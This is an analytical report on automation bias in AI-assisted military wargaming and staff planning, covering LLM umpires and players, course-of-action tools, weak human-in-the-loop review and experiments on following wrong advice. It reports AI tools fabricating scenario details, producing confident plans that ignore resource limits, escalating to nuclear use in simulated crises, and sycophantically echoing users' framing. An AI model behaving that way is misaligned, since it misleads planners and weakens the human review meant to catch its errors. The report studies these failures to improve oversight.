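# Over-trust and automation bias in AI-supported wargaming and military decision-making

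## AI wargaming and planning tools, and the errors people make with them

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, which leads people to check it too little or disregard evidence against it. Aviation has long had this problem, and it has reached military planning because staffs now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft plans, play opponents in wargames, umpire the games and analyse the results. Most of the new tools use large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produce fluent text on nearly any subject whether or not the content is right. Officers can also make the opposite error of rejecting sound advice because a machine produced it, which wastes time and sometimes means losing the better plan.

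### What a wargame is for

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and see the consequences. The Prussian army had one by the early nineteenth century, when Lieutenant von Reisswitz showed his *Kriegsspiel* to the chief of the general staff. Its rules were so laborious that other officers later replaced the charts and tables with the umpire's judgement. War Room's *Back to the Basics in Wargaming*, by Thomas Spahr, Layton Mandle and Mike Stinchfield of the US Army War College, recounts this change and the resulting complaint that nobody present knew how to run the freer game properly. Wargamers call the umpire's work adjudication, and they still disagree about how much of it rules should decide.

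*Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, 2026) describes how a turn works in a traditional game at the US Naval War College. Players write orders for their forces. Umpires, usually working overnight, carry out the orders as a competent subordinate commander would, and experts decide the result of any fighting. The players then receive the new situation and write their next orders.

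Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, separate games that educate and train from analytical games, which answer a question. Some analytical games explore a new problem once or twice. Others are meant to be repeated many times, so that planners can draw inferences from the pattern of results. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) uses "analytic" only for games that work like scientific experiments, with controlled variables and enough runs for a statistical test, and says that most games called analytic don't meet this standard.

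How much an umpire's mistake matters depends on the purpose of the game. Faculty at the Army War College altered outcomes on purpose, for instance to make students spend resources on recovering a disabled ship. That is good teaching, but it would spoil the result of an analytical game. A rough estimate of losses is acceptable in a teaching game if the students learn to plan, whereas a bad estimate in an analytical game may end up in a real war plan.

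Panda and Reddie add that a wargame produces data about people, such as what the players decided, how they reasoned, and which intelligence they ignored. This is why the discussion after the game matters so much. It also means that a game in which software plays every role produces evidence about the software rather than about people.

### Wargaming inside staff planning

Officers also use "wargaming" for one step in writing a plan. No commander can absorb all the intelligence, logistics and terrain data relevant to an operation, so a staff divides the work among sections, and each section advises on its own part. US Army doctrine arranges the work in seven steps, called the military decision-making process. The staff receive the mission, analyse it, and develop several candidate plans for achieving it, called courses of action (COAs). They wargame each COA and compare them. The commander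 then chooses one, and the staff write the order.

In the wargaming step, the staff talk or play through each course of action (COA) as a sequence of friendly action, likely enemy reaction and friendly counteraction. They note losses, timings and the points at which the commander will have to make a decision, then use those notes to compare the COAs. Early errors therefore affect later steps. The commander cannot choose a COA that nobody developed, and a loss estimate that is too low can make the worst plan look like the one with the fewest losses.

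Human staffs also make these errors without AI. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 13)*, in the newsletter Wargaming Weekly, mentions a US Army air-defence unit that built an AI tool because its own wargaming step gave unrealistic estimates of casualties and destroyed equipment. A tool's influence also depends on the planning step in which it is used. Software that develops courses of action (COAs) determines which options the staff can choose from, while software that wargames them provides the evidence for that choice. A staff that uses one model for both steps has no independent test of the plan, because the same assumption may shape both the COA and the estimate of how it will perform.

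### The jobs AI does

AI is now used for at least five tasks in wargaming and planning: writing scenarios, umpiring, playing a side, analysing game records and generating courses of action (COAs). The tools differ widely in maturity.

The Army War College used an LLM to write scenario material and to umpire in Pacific Strategy, a three-day teaching game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that a few seminars tried in academic year 2026. The LLM wrote much of the scenario as the game unfolded, including intelligence summaries, a timeline of events for a six-month crisis, weather and orders from national leaders. As umpire, it compared both teams' plans with the course material and the scenario book, identified where the plans conflicted and recommended an outcome. The faculty gave it no criteria in this first trial, and it used three tensions of its own, including risk against decisiveness,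 which happened to resemble the curriculum. For large-scale combat, the faculty decided who won and the LLM supplied the losses, reporting in one case that two Chinese amphibious brigades had lost about 70 per cent of their force. War Room describes no combat model behind that figure, though it looks like a calculation. Instructors had to edit out occasional fabrications. The game is still a pilot, and it ran largely on commercial chatbots after the government's own tool kept freezing.

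AI players are experimental too. In the War on the Rocks trial, LLMs played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The crisis ended without war when the players set their own aims, and again after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. It ended in nuclear use when the designers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. Because they ran each version only a few times, the experimenters say they cannot tell whether escalation comes from the model or from the game's objectives. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, proposes using AI-enabled wargames to test how well people and AI work together.

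For the analysis of game records the best recent example is Global 21, which the Naval War College ran for the commander of the US Pacific Fleet. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days. Analysts fed game data into the Multi-Agent Generative Engine (MAGE), a system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, which helped identify findings on the game's research questions, and they tried several LLMs as well. They kept MAGE's findings apart from their own and compared the two sets afterwards. Compton and colleagues conclude that such tools are improving but cannot yet handle the complexity of wargame data: they have trouble seeing which individual decisions mattered and joining up information from different sources. (The article calls the tools "super intelligence", or SI. The Trump administration has adopted that term for AI in official documents, as MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command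 Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) explains, and it implies nothing about the tools' ability.)

Global 21 also used Virtual Wizard, a suite of simulation tools, to help the umpires work out which ships each side could find and track. The simulation needed exact courses, speeds and salvo sizes that fleet-level players do not normally specify, so a few officers on a "Battle Watch" supplied these while the simulation ran. Analysts then had to separate the watch officers' choices from the commanders'. A summary that mixed the two would read as smoothly as an accurate one, but it would credit commanders with decisions they never made.

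Generating courses of action (COAs) is the job closest to operations. In June 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, began a project called Agent Network. Its AI programs are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the programs will recommend COAs. The project is less advanced than "launches" suggests. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes a phased effort that starts with a common framework and puts initial targeting agents into use within the first year.

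GenAI.mil, by contrast, is in service. It is a general portal through which defence personnel use commercial models, and staffs can use it for planning documents. In May, Stanley told Congress, as head of the CDAO, that the portal had over 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 AI agents (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Stanley also said more than 30,000 people had received training, which is roughly one for every forty users at that time. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal at the end of August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). By late September, a senior official was claiming over two million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

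The specialised wargaming tools are mostly pilots supervised by experts, while the tool most staff officers have access to is a general chatbot. Over-trust is probably a more urgent concern with the chatbot, because a captain drafting a course of action (COA) on GenAI.mil has no team of analysts preparing a second set of findings.

### Following and rejecting advice

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms that automation bias usually takes. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice from the tool. For example, a planner might approve a route over a bridge too weak for tanks because the software proposed it. In an omission error, a person misses something because the tool did not raise it, such as a planner who overlooks fuel when the software does not flag it.

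People can also over-trust software less advanced than AI. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was wrong.

Algorithm aversion, the reverse, means rejecting automated advice that is correct or better than one's own judgement. Calibrated reliance means relying on a tool as much as its accuracy on the task justifies. Rubber-stamping means formally approving output without examining it.

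As an example with invented numbers, suppose a planning tool produces 100 plans, of which 80 are sound and 20 contain a serious fault, and a staff reviews all of them.

| | Staff follow the advice | Staff reject the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 68 (sound plans used) | 12 (sound plans thrown away) | 80 |
| Advice wrong | 14 (commission errors) | 6 (faults caught) | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

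The table has no cell for omission errors because it covers only advice that the tool gave. A single case does not prove a bias, since someone who sensibly follows a tool that is right 95 times in 100 will still sometimes be wrong. People show bias when they keep following the tool even though its record, or the evidence in front of them, gives them reason to stop. Algorithm aversion is also a pattern across cases, and some of the 12 rejections may have been reasonable caution.

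This staff made the right decision 74 times, using 68 sound plans and catching 6 bad ones. If they had accepted every plan without reading it, they would have been right 80 times. Careless acceptance would therefore have scored higher than their review, which is one reason a count of right decisions is a poor measure.

Whether the review in the table is worth doing depends on how much worse it is to accept a faulty plan than to reject a sound one. Let rejecting a sound plan be a loss of 1 unit, for the hours spent on a replacement, and accepting a faulty plan a loss of *k* units. Assume for the moment that the staff's own replacement plans are always sound, and ignore the work of replacing a faulty plan, which somebody had to do anyway. The total loss is 20*k* for accepting everything, 80 for rejecting everything and 14*k* + 12 for the review. The review therefore has the smallest loss only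 if *k* is between 2 and about 4.9. At *k* = 10, the loss is 200 for accepting everything, 80 for rejecting everything and 152 for the review, so a staff who review this badly would do better to switch the tool off.

Rejecting every plan is not calibrated either. Suppose that 60 of the 100 plans concern routine resupply, where the tool is right 57 times, and 40 concern river crossings under fire, where it is right 23 times. Accepting all the resupply plans lets through 3 faulty ones, for a loss of 30 units at 10 units each. Rejecting all the crossing plans discards 23 sound ones, which adds 23 units at 1 unit each. The total loss is 53, well below any of the other three, before anyone has examined a single plan. The gain comes entirely from knowing where the tool is good, which a blanket rule to accept or reject ignores. Approving plans at the tool's overall accuracy rate does not help, because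 a staff who approved 80 of the 100 plans at random would, on average, approve 16 of the 20 faulty ones.

The assumption about replacement plans also makes scepticism look better than it should. Human planners under time pressure write bad plans too, so a commander who rejects a sound plan may end up fighting with a worse one. In one Air Force experiment at Nellis, raters found fewer of the human plans viable than of the software's.

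### Why an approver is not yet a check

Armed forces usually answer these worries by saying that a human makes the decisions. The Department of War says that Agent Network keeps commanders in charge of every decision. MeriTalk reports that the general who leads Army Cyber Command says a human in the loop safeguards all the work of its AI agents. Both statements are about authority, but a commander with full authority to reject a plan may still have no way to tell that it is bad.

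Approval works as a check only to the extent that staff approve faulty plans less often than sound ones. In the table, the staff approved 85 per cent of the sound plans (68 of 80) and 14 of the 20 faulty ones, a fault-acceptance rate of 70 per cent. A plan from this tool had an 80 per cent chance of being sound before review and an 83 per cent chance (68 in 82) after approval. Rubber-stamping would not have raised the chance at all, although an officer's name would still have appeared on the order.

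A 2026 War on the Rocks essay on AI in headquarters argues that reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from building one. The officer who built the plan knows which assumptions were shaky, but a reviewer who sees only the finished text has to guess which ones to question. Better models make guessing harder because weak assumptions are more difficult to spot in more coherent text.

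Responsibility alone does not keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues recount the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The driver was supposed to supervise the system, but he was watching a film and ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The software failed to tell a white trailer from a bright sky. The US road-safety regulator later found that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

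Knowing more about the tool would help users, but the Pentagon has been slow to teach them. Congressional auditors found that its office for responsible AI had filled three of ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that the shortfall could make it harder to teach service members when they should not default to a machine's judgement.

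Nobody can detect the problem from an approval log without also knowing which plans were faulty. The staff in the table would record 82 approvals and 18 rejections, but so would a nearly perfect staff that used all 80 sound plans and let only 2 faulty ones through.

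## Why planners defer to AI plans and game results

The staff in the example approved 14 of 20 faulty plans, and their log would not show why. Psychologists, military researchers and wargamers have proposed several causes. Experiments support some of them, while others rest on a few observations or on argument alone. The causes tend to occur together. For example, an officer short of time may receive a polished plan from a tool with a good record before anyone has thought of an alternative.

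### Anchoring on the first plan

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information received. Staff who start from a tool's plan tend to adjust it, for example by moving a battalion or changing a timing, when they should ask whether a quite different plan would be better. In a headquarters, this would produce three courses of action (COAs) that are small variations of the same plan.

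Researchers measure the pull of advice with a ratio, the weight of advice. If *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it outright. Suppose an officer thinks a division needs 12 days of fuel, then sees the tool's estimate of 20 and settles on 16. The weight is (16 − 12) / (20 − 12), or 0.5.

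In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate shown. In their statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one. This is good evidence that AI advice influences trained people, but weaker evidence of a bias, because Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally rational to give about half the weight to well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate. The pathologists had also already made their own judgement, whereas staff who consult an AI tool before thinking about the problem have none to return to.

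The clearest military example comes from the US Army War College. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game on 18 July 2025 in a course for theatre army staffs, which run the Army's part of operations across a region, here the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. At first, the organisers discouraged the team from using it because of earlier trials. As soon as they permitted it, in an early phase of the game, the players asked Donovan for solutions. It produced a plan that looked valid but ignored resource limits.

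Thirty minutes into play, the players realised their resources could not support the plan. One of them deferred to the tool anyway, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say this bias delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose.

The remark is significant because the team already knew about the shortage when the player made it. Accepting the plan at the start could have been ordinary carelessness, but the player was now treating the tool's approval as a reason to discount a known problem, which closely fits the definition of automation bias. Still, it was one remark in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf report no comparison with a team that got the same faulty plan from a colleague. People become attached to human plans too, so the game can't show how much of the anchoring was due to the tool.

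### Fluent text and exact figures

Human planners who have not thought a problem through usually write plans with visible gaps, so readers learn to judge the thinking quickly by the quality of the document. This doesn't work with an LLM, whose plans look complete even when they are wrong. A busy reviewer who would send back a human draft because its fuel table is missing will pass an AI draft in which the fuel table is invented.

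Exact figures also encourage deference. "Losses of 34 per cent" sounds more like a measurement than "about a third" does, though both may come from the same guess. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argues in a Modern War Institute essay that people mistake AI's statistical predictions for definitive guidance because the output sounds so confident and precise.

Military respect for numbers is much older than AI. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes how the US Defense Department under Robert McNamara measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors. American commanders kept reporting them, although only 2 per cent thought the measure effective, according to a later study. Gallitelli still sees some value in numbers. He cites work on 752 battles in which force ratios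 and casualty estimates helped to explain who won, along with morale, surprise and other factors that are hard to count.

Precise wording alone may make people defer to AI, but this is less certain. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people change their beliefs after an AI recommendation. The paper suggests LLM advice may be more persuasive because an LLM can explain itself, but leaves the effects of precision and wording to future experiments.

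### Agreement with the user's framing

Sycophancy is the tendency of an LLM to go along with the views or assumptions in the user's request. An officer who asks how to make the northern route work will probably get ways to make it work, even if another route would be better. When staff know which course of action the commander prefers, their prompts may reflect that preference, and the tool's answer will then look like independent support for it.

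There is little evidence from military planning that AI tools lean towards the user's opinion. Dustin League and William Dawson, who ran the War on the Rocks trial, list sensitivity to prompting among the known weaknesses of LLMs. In their own games, described earlier, nuclear use followed a change in one side's stated objective. Both points show that the prompt affects the answer, but not that the tool favours the user's opinion. Agreement may also come from the reader rather than the tool. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* raises the possibility that advice from an opaque algorithm reinforces what people already believe.

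A second War College observation shows how a tool and its users can miss the same issue. In a national security crisis exercise on 1 July 2025, Army strategists on their basic course used Donovan to help develop US policy positions in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The lead facilitator remarked afterwards that student proposals had been leaving out Taiwan and wider regional interests since Taiwan stopped being a popular topic in the news. These students left Taiwan out for the entire event, and Donovan's output never mentioned it. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so nothing in the material prompted the tool to include it.

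Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent and that no amount of prompting will overcome this. One exercise can't support a claim that broad. They don't say whether anyone asked Donovan what the proposals had missed. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better. The tool didn't cause the omission, since the facilitator had seen the same gap in other student work. But Donovan didn't correct it either, and a staff might easily have taken that as a sign that nothing was missing.

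The students did not defer to the tool on everything. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. They could see and challenge that recommendation, but nothing on the screen prompted them to debate Taiwan.

Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both events "anecdotal and experiential". Wilcox also came to the events with a settled view. In the Modern War Institute's *NeoCentaur*, written two months earlier, he and William Barry had already warned that badly implemented models suppress novelty and initiative. Even Scale AI, which makes Donovan, describes experiments with AI in wargaming as "weakly instrumented", with too little comparative evidence, in its *Agentic Warfare*.

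A more favourable account comes from the Army's Command and General Staff College, where AI led novice planners to apply doctrine more deeply in a November 2025 wargame, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The two colleges' accounts are compatible because an LLM can readily bring written doctrine to a novice's attention, whereas Taiwan was missing from everything the tool had been given for the exercise.

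### Good records and the cost of checking

People check a tool less after weeks of checking and finding no errors. Wilcox and Metcalf illustrate this with a fictional officer who has one minute to approve a strike recommended by an AI that has made no visible mistake all week. Their example isn't evidence, but Rosbach and colleagues review research in which people sided with automation when they trusted it more than their own judgement. In the pathology experiment, the more experienced experts relied on the AI less. If the same holds in a headquarters, a new captain would be less likely than a more experienced officer to question a well-regarded tool.

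Checking less after a run of good plans is reasonable up to a point, but a short run is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. A tool that gets one plan in ten seriously wrong still has about a 12 per cent chance of producing 20 sound plans in a row (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The run may also come from easy work, such as the routine resupply plans in the earlier example, and so be no evidence of how well the tool plans river crossings. Once staff stop checking, they can't tell whether the plans are still sound, because they count every fault they miss as a success.

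Checking a plan also takes far longer than accepting it. Suppose a planning tool writes ten courses of action in seconds and an officer needs five minutes to review each one. The review takes 50 minutes. A faster tool would not shorten the review, and a tool that wrote twenty courses of action would double it.

Without an AI tool, a staff might spend six hours writing three courses of action and 15 minutes reviewing them, so review takes 4 per cent of the total time. If the tool writes ten plans in one minute and an officer needs five minutes to review each, review takes 50 of the 51 minutes, or 98 per cent. A chief of staff who wants a faster process then has little else to cut. With only 20 minutes, the officer can review four plans properly and leave six unread, or spend two minutes on each. Five officers could split the plans and finish in ten minutes, but comparing the plans would be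 hard because no one would have read all ten.

Reviewing a plan probably takes longer than five minutes. The War College team needed half an hour of play to see that it lacked the resources for its plan. At that rate, reviewing ten plans would take five hours.

A check is worth making if *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than the effort it takes, where *p* is the chance that the plan is faulty, *d* is the chance that the check catches the fault and *L* is the loss that catching it would prevent. If 5 per cent of plans are faulty and reviewers catch 30 per cent of the faults, as the staff in the earlier example did, a five-minute check is worth making only if a fault would waste more than 5 / (0.05 × 0.30), or about 333 minutes of work. A serious fault in a real operation does far more damage than that. In an exercise it may lead only to an awkward half-hour at the debrief, so staffs who practise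 mainly in exercises may learn that checking isn't worth the trouble. Moreover, the loss falls on the soldiers carrying out the plan rather than on the reviewer who gives up the five minutes.

Rosbach and colleagues note earlier work suggesting that the difficulty of verifying output may contribute to automation bias, even among people with only one task. Adding a human checker does not remove that difficulty. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) points out that a mandatory human check can undo the saving in mental effort that justified the tool. She also gives a case in which people should defer. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. But a catapult launch is a narrow task that crews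 have repeated many thousands of times with visible results, and no planning tool has a comparable record for campaign plans.

Time pressure should make planners more likely to defer to AI, but studies disagree about whether hurried people rely more on automation. They did in the pathology experiment. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study with the same result and another in which people relied on automation less when time was critical.

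A Navy game in October 2023 shows what the pressure can look like. *Wargaming continues to evolve as a valuable resource for the U.S. Navy* (Coghill, 2024) describes how six staff from a Navy laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, ran computer models to help the umpires. They evaluated 30 to 40 scenarios in a week, always to the umpires' deadline. Senior officials once urged them to build a model on the spot to test a possible solution. An engineer on the team recalled that players and subject experts were looking around the room, wondering what the modellers thought had happened. Coghill presents the week as a success for modelling, and it may have been, but the experts best able to question the modellers' results were waiting for the modellers to tell them what had happened.

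### Blame and silence

Overriding a tool can be riskier for an officer's career than following it. Hay argues in the Modern War Institute essay that people may judge a commander negligent or reckless if he relies on his own expertise and is wrong. A commander who followed the AI can reply that he used the most advanced tool available.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how strong this incentive could be. Suppose an officer receives 10 units of blame for wrongly overriding the tool and 3 for wrongly following it. If the officer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is faulty, the expected blame is 0.4 × 10 = 4 units for overriding and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for following. Following is safer for the officer even though the plan is probably faulty. Overriding becomes safer only if the officer is more than about 77 per cent (10/13) sure that the plan is faulty.

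Hay's case rests mostly on argument, and nobody has measured such blame in a military staff. The incentive could also reverse under a commander who distrusts AI, where officers might reject sound plans to avoid the embarrassment of having believed a machine that was wrong. Officers also can't rely on the tool as an excuse, since Kahn expects armed forces to hold commanders and operators responsible for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already do when ships run aground.

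Hay also describes NASA flight-deck experiments with electronic checklists that gave automated cues. When the cues were wrong, crews tended to follow them, and they talked to each other less before deciding than crews with paper checklists did. Staff planning depends on this kind of discussion. The logistics officer is supposed to object when the operations officer's plan needs more fuel than is available, but may not do so if both assume the tool has already checked the fuel requirements.

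### What wargames add

Wargames make all of this harder to correct because no real outcome follows to check them against. A staff that accepts an AI umpire's ruling on a battle in the Taiwan Strait may never find out whether it was right. Rubel (2006) observes in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that most wargames concern the future in some way, so he judges a game's knowledge by its practical usefulness for the warfare it projects. Until that war happens, people have to judge usefulness by other means, such as whether the result seems plausible, and fluent text and exact figures easily make a result seem plausible. Comparing one game with another would help a little, but ARI, an AI policy group, says that classified games collect their data in an insular way that prevents analysis across games.

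A large number of game runs can look like a substitute for real outcomes. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) has built a system called SAGE in which chatbots can play every role in a policy crisis, and its developers say they can run hundreds of games in days and look for patterns. League and Dawson explain in War on the Rocks that repetition alone can't validate such results, because repeating a biased measurement makes it more precise without correcting the bias.

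Running a simulation more times reduces random error but doesn't correct a flaw in the model. Suppose that Blue's true chance of winning a battle is 50 per cent, but a model that overrates Blue's missiles puts it at 70 per cent. After 100 runs, an analyst will report roughly 70 per cent, plus or minus 9 points. After 10,000 runs, the margin shrinks to about 0.9 points, but the estimate is still about 20 points too high. Staff who use the margin of error to judge how far to trust the result will therefore be most confident when they have the most runs.

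AI players can also share cruder assumptions. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation on the board. They recommend varying the models, vendors and prompts and checking the results against something outside the model. Using different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and LLMs trained on much the same text may all have learned that France invaded Russia in 1812.

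SAGE's developers told Breaking Defense that games without humans tend to "go off the rails" and that the aim is to find outliers and patterns for people to think about, rather than "the answer" (*Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools*, 2025). Headquarters staff can easily miss these caveats when the results reach them as a summary such as "Blue won 412 of 600 games".

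A vivid game can also feel like real experience, and players remember losing a carrier in a game better than they remember any report. A foreword in *Forging Wargamers*, a Marine Corps University book, repeats the claim that games stimulate the same parts of the brain as learning from real experience. However, feeling that one has learned something is a poor guide to whether one has. A critical essay in War on the Rocks describes people who leave loosely run games "wildly enthusiastic" but struggle to name one insight that most of them did not already have.

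The experience can still be valuable. After the Second World War, Admiral Chester Nimitz said the Naval War College had played the war with Japan so often that nothing in it was a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. His exception is similar to the absence of Taiwan from the students' papers, because a game cannot prepare its players for something nobody put into it.

### The argument about false precision

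In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), all of the Naval War College, argue against relying on models to umpire. They hold that a wargame explores how people decide under stress with incomplete information, so it can't forecast a war and seldom needs exact results. When a human umpire rules that a carrier survived a missile salvo, players can ask for the reasons, dispute them and perhaps change the ruling. But people often accept the same ruling from a model without question, because detailed charts and probabilities lend it a "veneer of scientific authority".

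Yet the model depends on assumptions about untested weapons and enemy behaviour, many of them hidden in code. Some simulations represent every ship and aircraft separately, and their programmers must decide in advance how each enemy platform will react to nearly anything US forces might do. Errors in those choices compound across thousands of platforms and several days of fighting. Players also start trying to beat the simulation. Compton and colleagues fear that commanders will learn the wrong lessons about the enemy and change real war plans to defeat a contrived opponent.

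Supporters of modelling dispute the favourable view of human umpires. Floros (2025), in *Wired for War (#Not)*, asks what criteria human umpires use to decide whether a missile hit. He recalls the Japanese games before the Battle of Midway, in which a senior umpire brought a sunken Japanese carrier back into play. A digital system, Floros argues, calculates its results from documented parameters, regardless of whose flagship is involved. It can also repeat a battle many times, which shows whether a result was typical or a rare fluke. Floros is a retired Greek vice admiral who now advises a wargame software company, so he has an interest in the answer. His point about umpires is still sound, because being able to dispute an umpire's reasons in theory is not much use to players when the umpire outranks them.

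Before the critics wrote, the Dahlgren modellers' chief mission engineer had told Coghill that modelling gives more confidence in a result than "a group of subject matter experts debating", and provides "hard data" on what will most likely happen. This is almost exactly the attitude that worries Compton and colleagues. More confidence is a benefit only if it is justified, and repeating a simulated battle averages out luck but leaves the model's assumptions unchanged.

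Other advocates want to connect games and models rather than rely on either alone. Davis (2022), in *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis*, describes a "model-game-model" approach, in which analysts use a model to prepare a game and then the game to improve the model. Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, want AI to help players understand how an adversary with mistaken beliefs might see the situation. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* says that current games are costly and opaque, and that generative AI could open them to many more people.

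APL tries to meet the objection through design. In its GenWar system, an LLM only translates a user's plain-English request into inputs for an established combat simulation, which rejects impossible inputs. An APL manager told Breaking Defense that the chatbot therefore can't land 16 aircraft on the moon. This safeguards against impossible inputs, but it would not catch a plausible mistranslation of what the commander wanted or a wrong assumption in the simulation itself. Johns Hopkins APL's page *GenWar Sim* offers the tool to "even novice users", who are the least likely to notice either error.

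Neither side has measured how often players accept a ruling from a model that they would have disputed from a human, though much of the argument depends on it. The two sides are closer in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Compton and colleagues accept models for questions that physics largely settles, such as which sensor can detect which ship, and they would let umpires draw on simulations of likely engagements run before the game. Two of the three then put this into practice with Virtual Wizard at Global 21. Compton and colleagues report that it made the detection results more faithful, but that it required people who could both run the models and judge whether the output made operational sense. Few people can do both, and a headquarters that buys the model without them will have nobody who can recognize when an answer looks wrong.

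## How often people follow wrong advice in experiments

Researchers measure automation bias by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. The rates range from about 4 per cent to about 80 per cent, partly because the tasks differ and partly because studies differ in which decisions they count. Most of the tasks are far simpler than military planning, because the experimenter has to know for certain which answer is right.

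### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants learned which features marked each side and practised on five pictures with immediate feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden.

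After most of these answers, participants received advice and could change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right. Because participants answered before seeing the advice, the researchers could see who changed their answers. However, participants who received no advice got no second chance to answer, so the experiment can't show how many people would have changed their answers without advice.

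The best-known finding is that people with some knowledge of AI are more likely to change an answer after AI advice than people with very little or a lot. Horowitz and Kahn gave each participant a score that combined factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using or programming it. Their statistical model puts the chance of changing an answer at 20 per cent for people with the lowest score, 25 per cent for those at the peak between the two extremes, and 16 per cent for those with the highest score. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this account, complete novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts trust it about the right amount.

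The curve is weaker evidence than it seems that people with a little knowledge of AI over-rely on it most. It counts every change of answer after AI advice, including changes from wrong to right, so it measures reliance rather than over-reliance. Its peak is also near the sample's average score, so if the curve is right, ordinary adults are the most inclined to follow AI, and "a little knowledge" means about as much as most people had in 2022. There is little evidence about real experts, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

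In another analysis, which comes closer to measuring good judgement, Horowitz and Kahn calculated how often people who had done badly in practice improved their answers when they changed them. The share of changes that were improvements rose from around 50 per cent among those who knew least about AI to nearly 70 per cent among those who knew most. This supports the idea that knowledge helps people tell good advice from bad. It doesn't show that a course on AI would have the same effect, because the researchers compared people who already differed, without teaching any of them about AI.

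Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every one right. This is sensible, since someone who can't tell the aircraft apart is unlikely to do much worse by following advice.

### West Point cadets and the denominator problem

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The main comparison used only the five easier pictures. In the harder ones, a feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice by eye.

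Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The rates adjusted for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI were 8.3 per cent and 18.2 per cent. Most of this increase appears to come from a change in the denominator rather than from the adjustment.

The raw rates seem to be calculated from all the easy trials with AI advice, 516 for cadets and 1,592 for civilians. The researchers made the advice wrong about half the time, so about half of those trials gave nobody a chance to follow wrong advice. The adjusted rates use only the 870 trials in which the advice was wrong, so they better measure how often people accept a faulty output. They are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. A rough check that halves the trial counts gives almost the same rates. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 trials (7.8 per cent),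 and civilians in 143 of about 796 (18.0 per cent).

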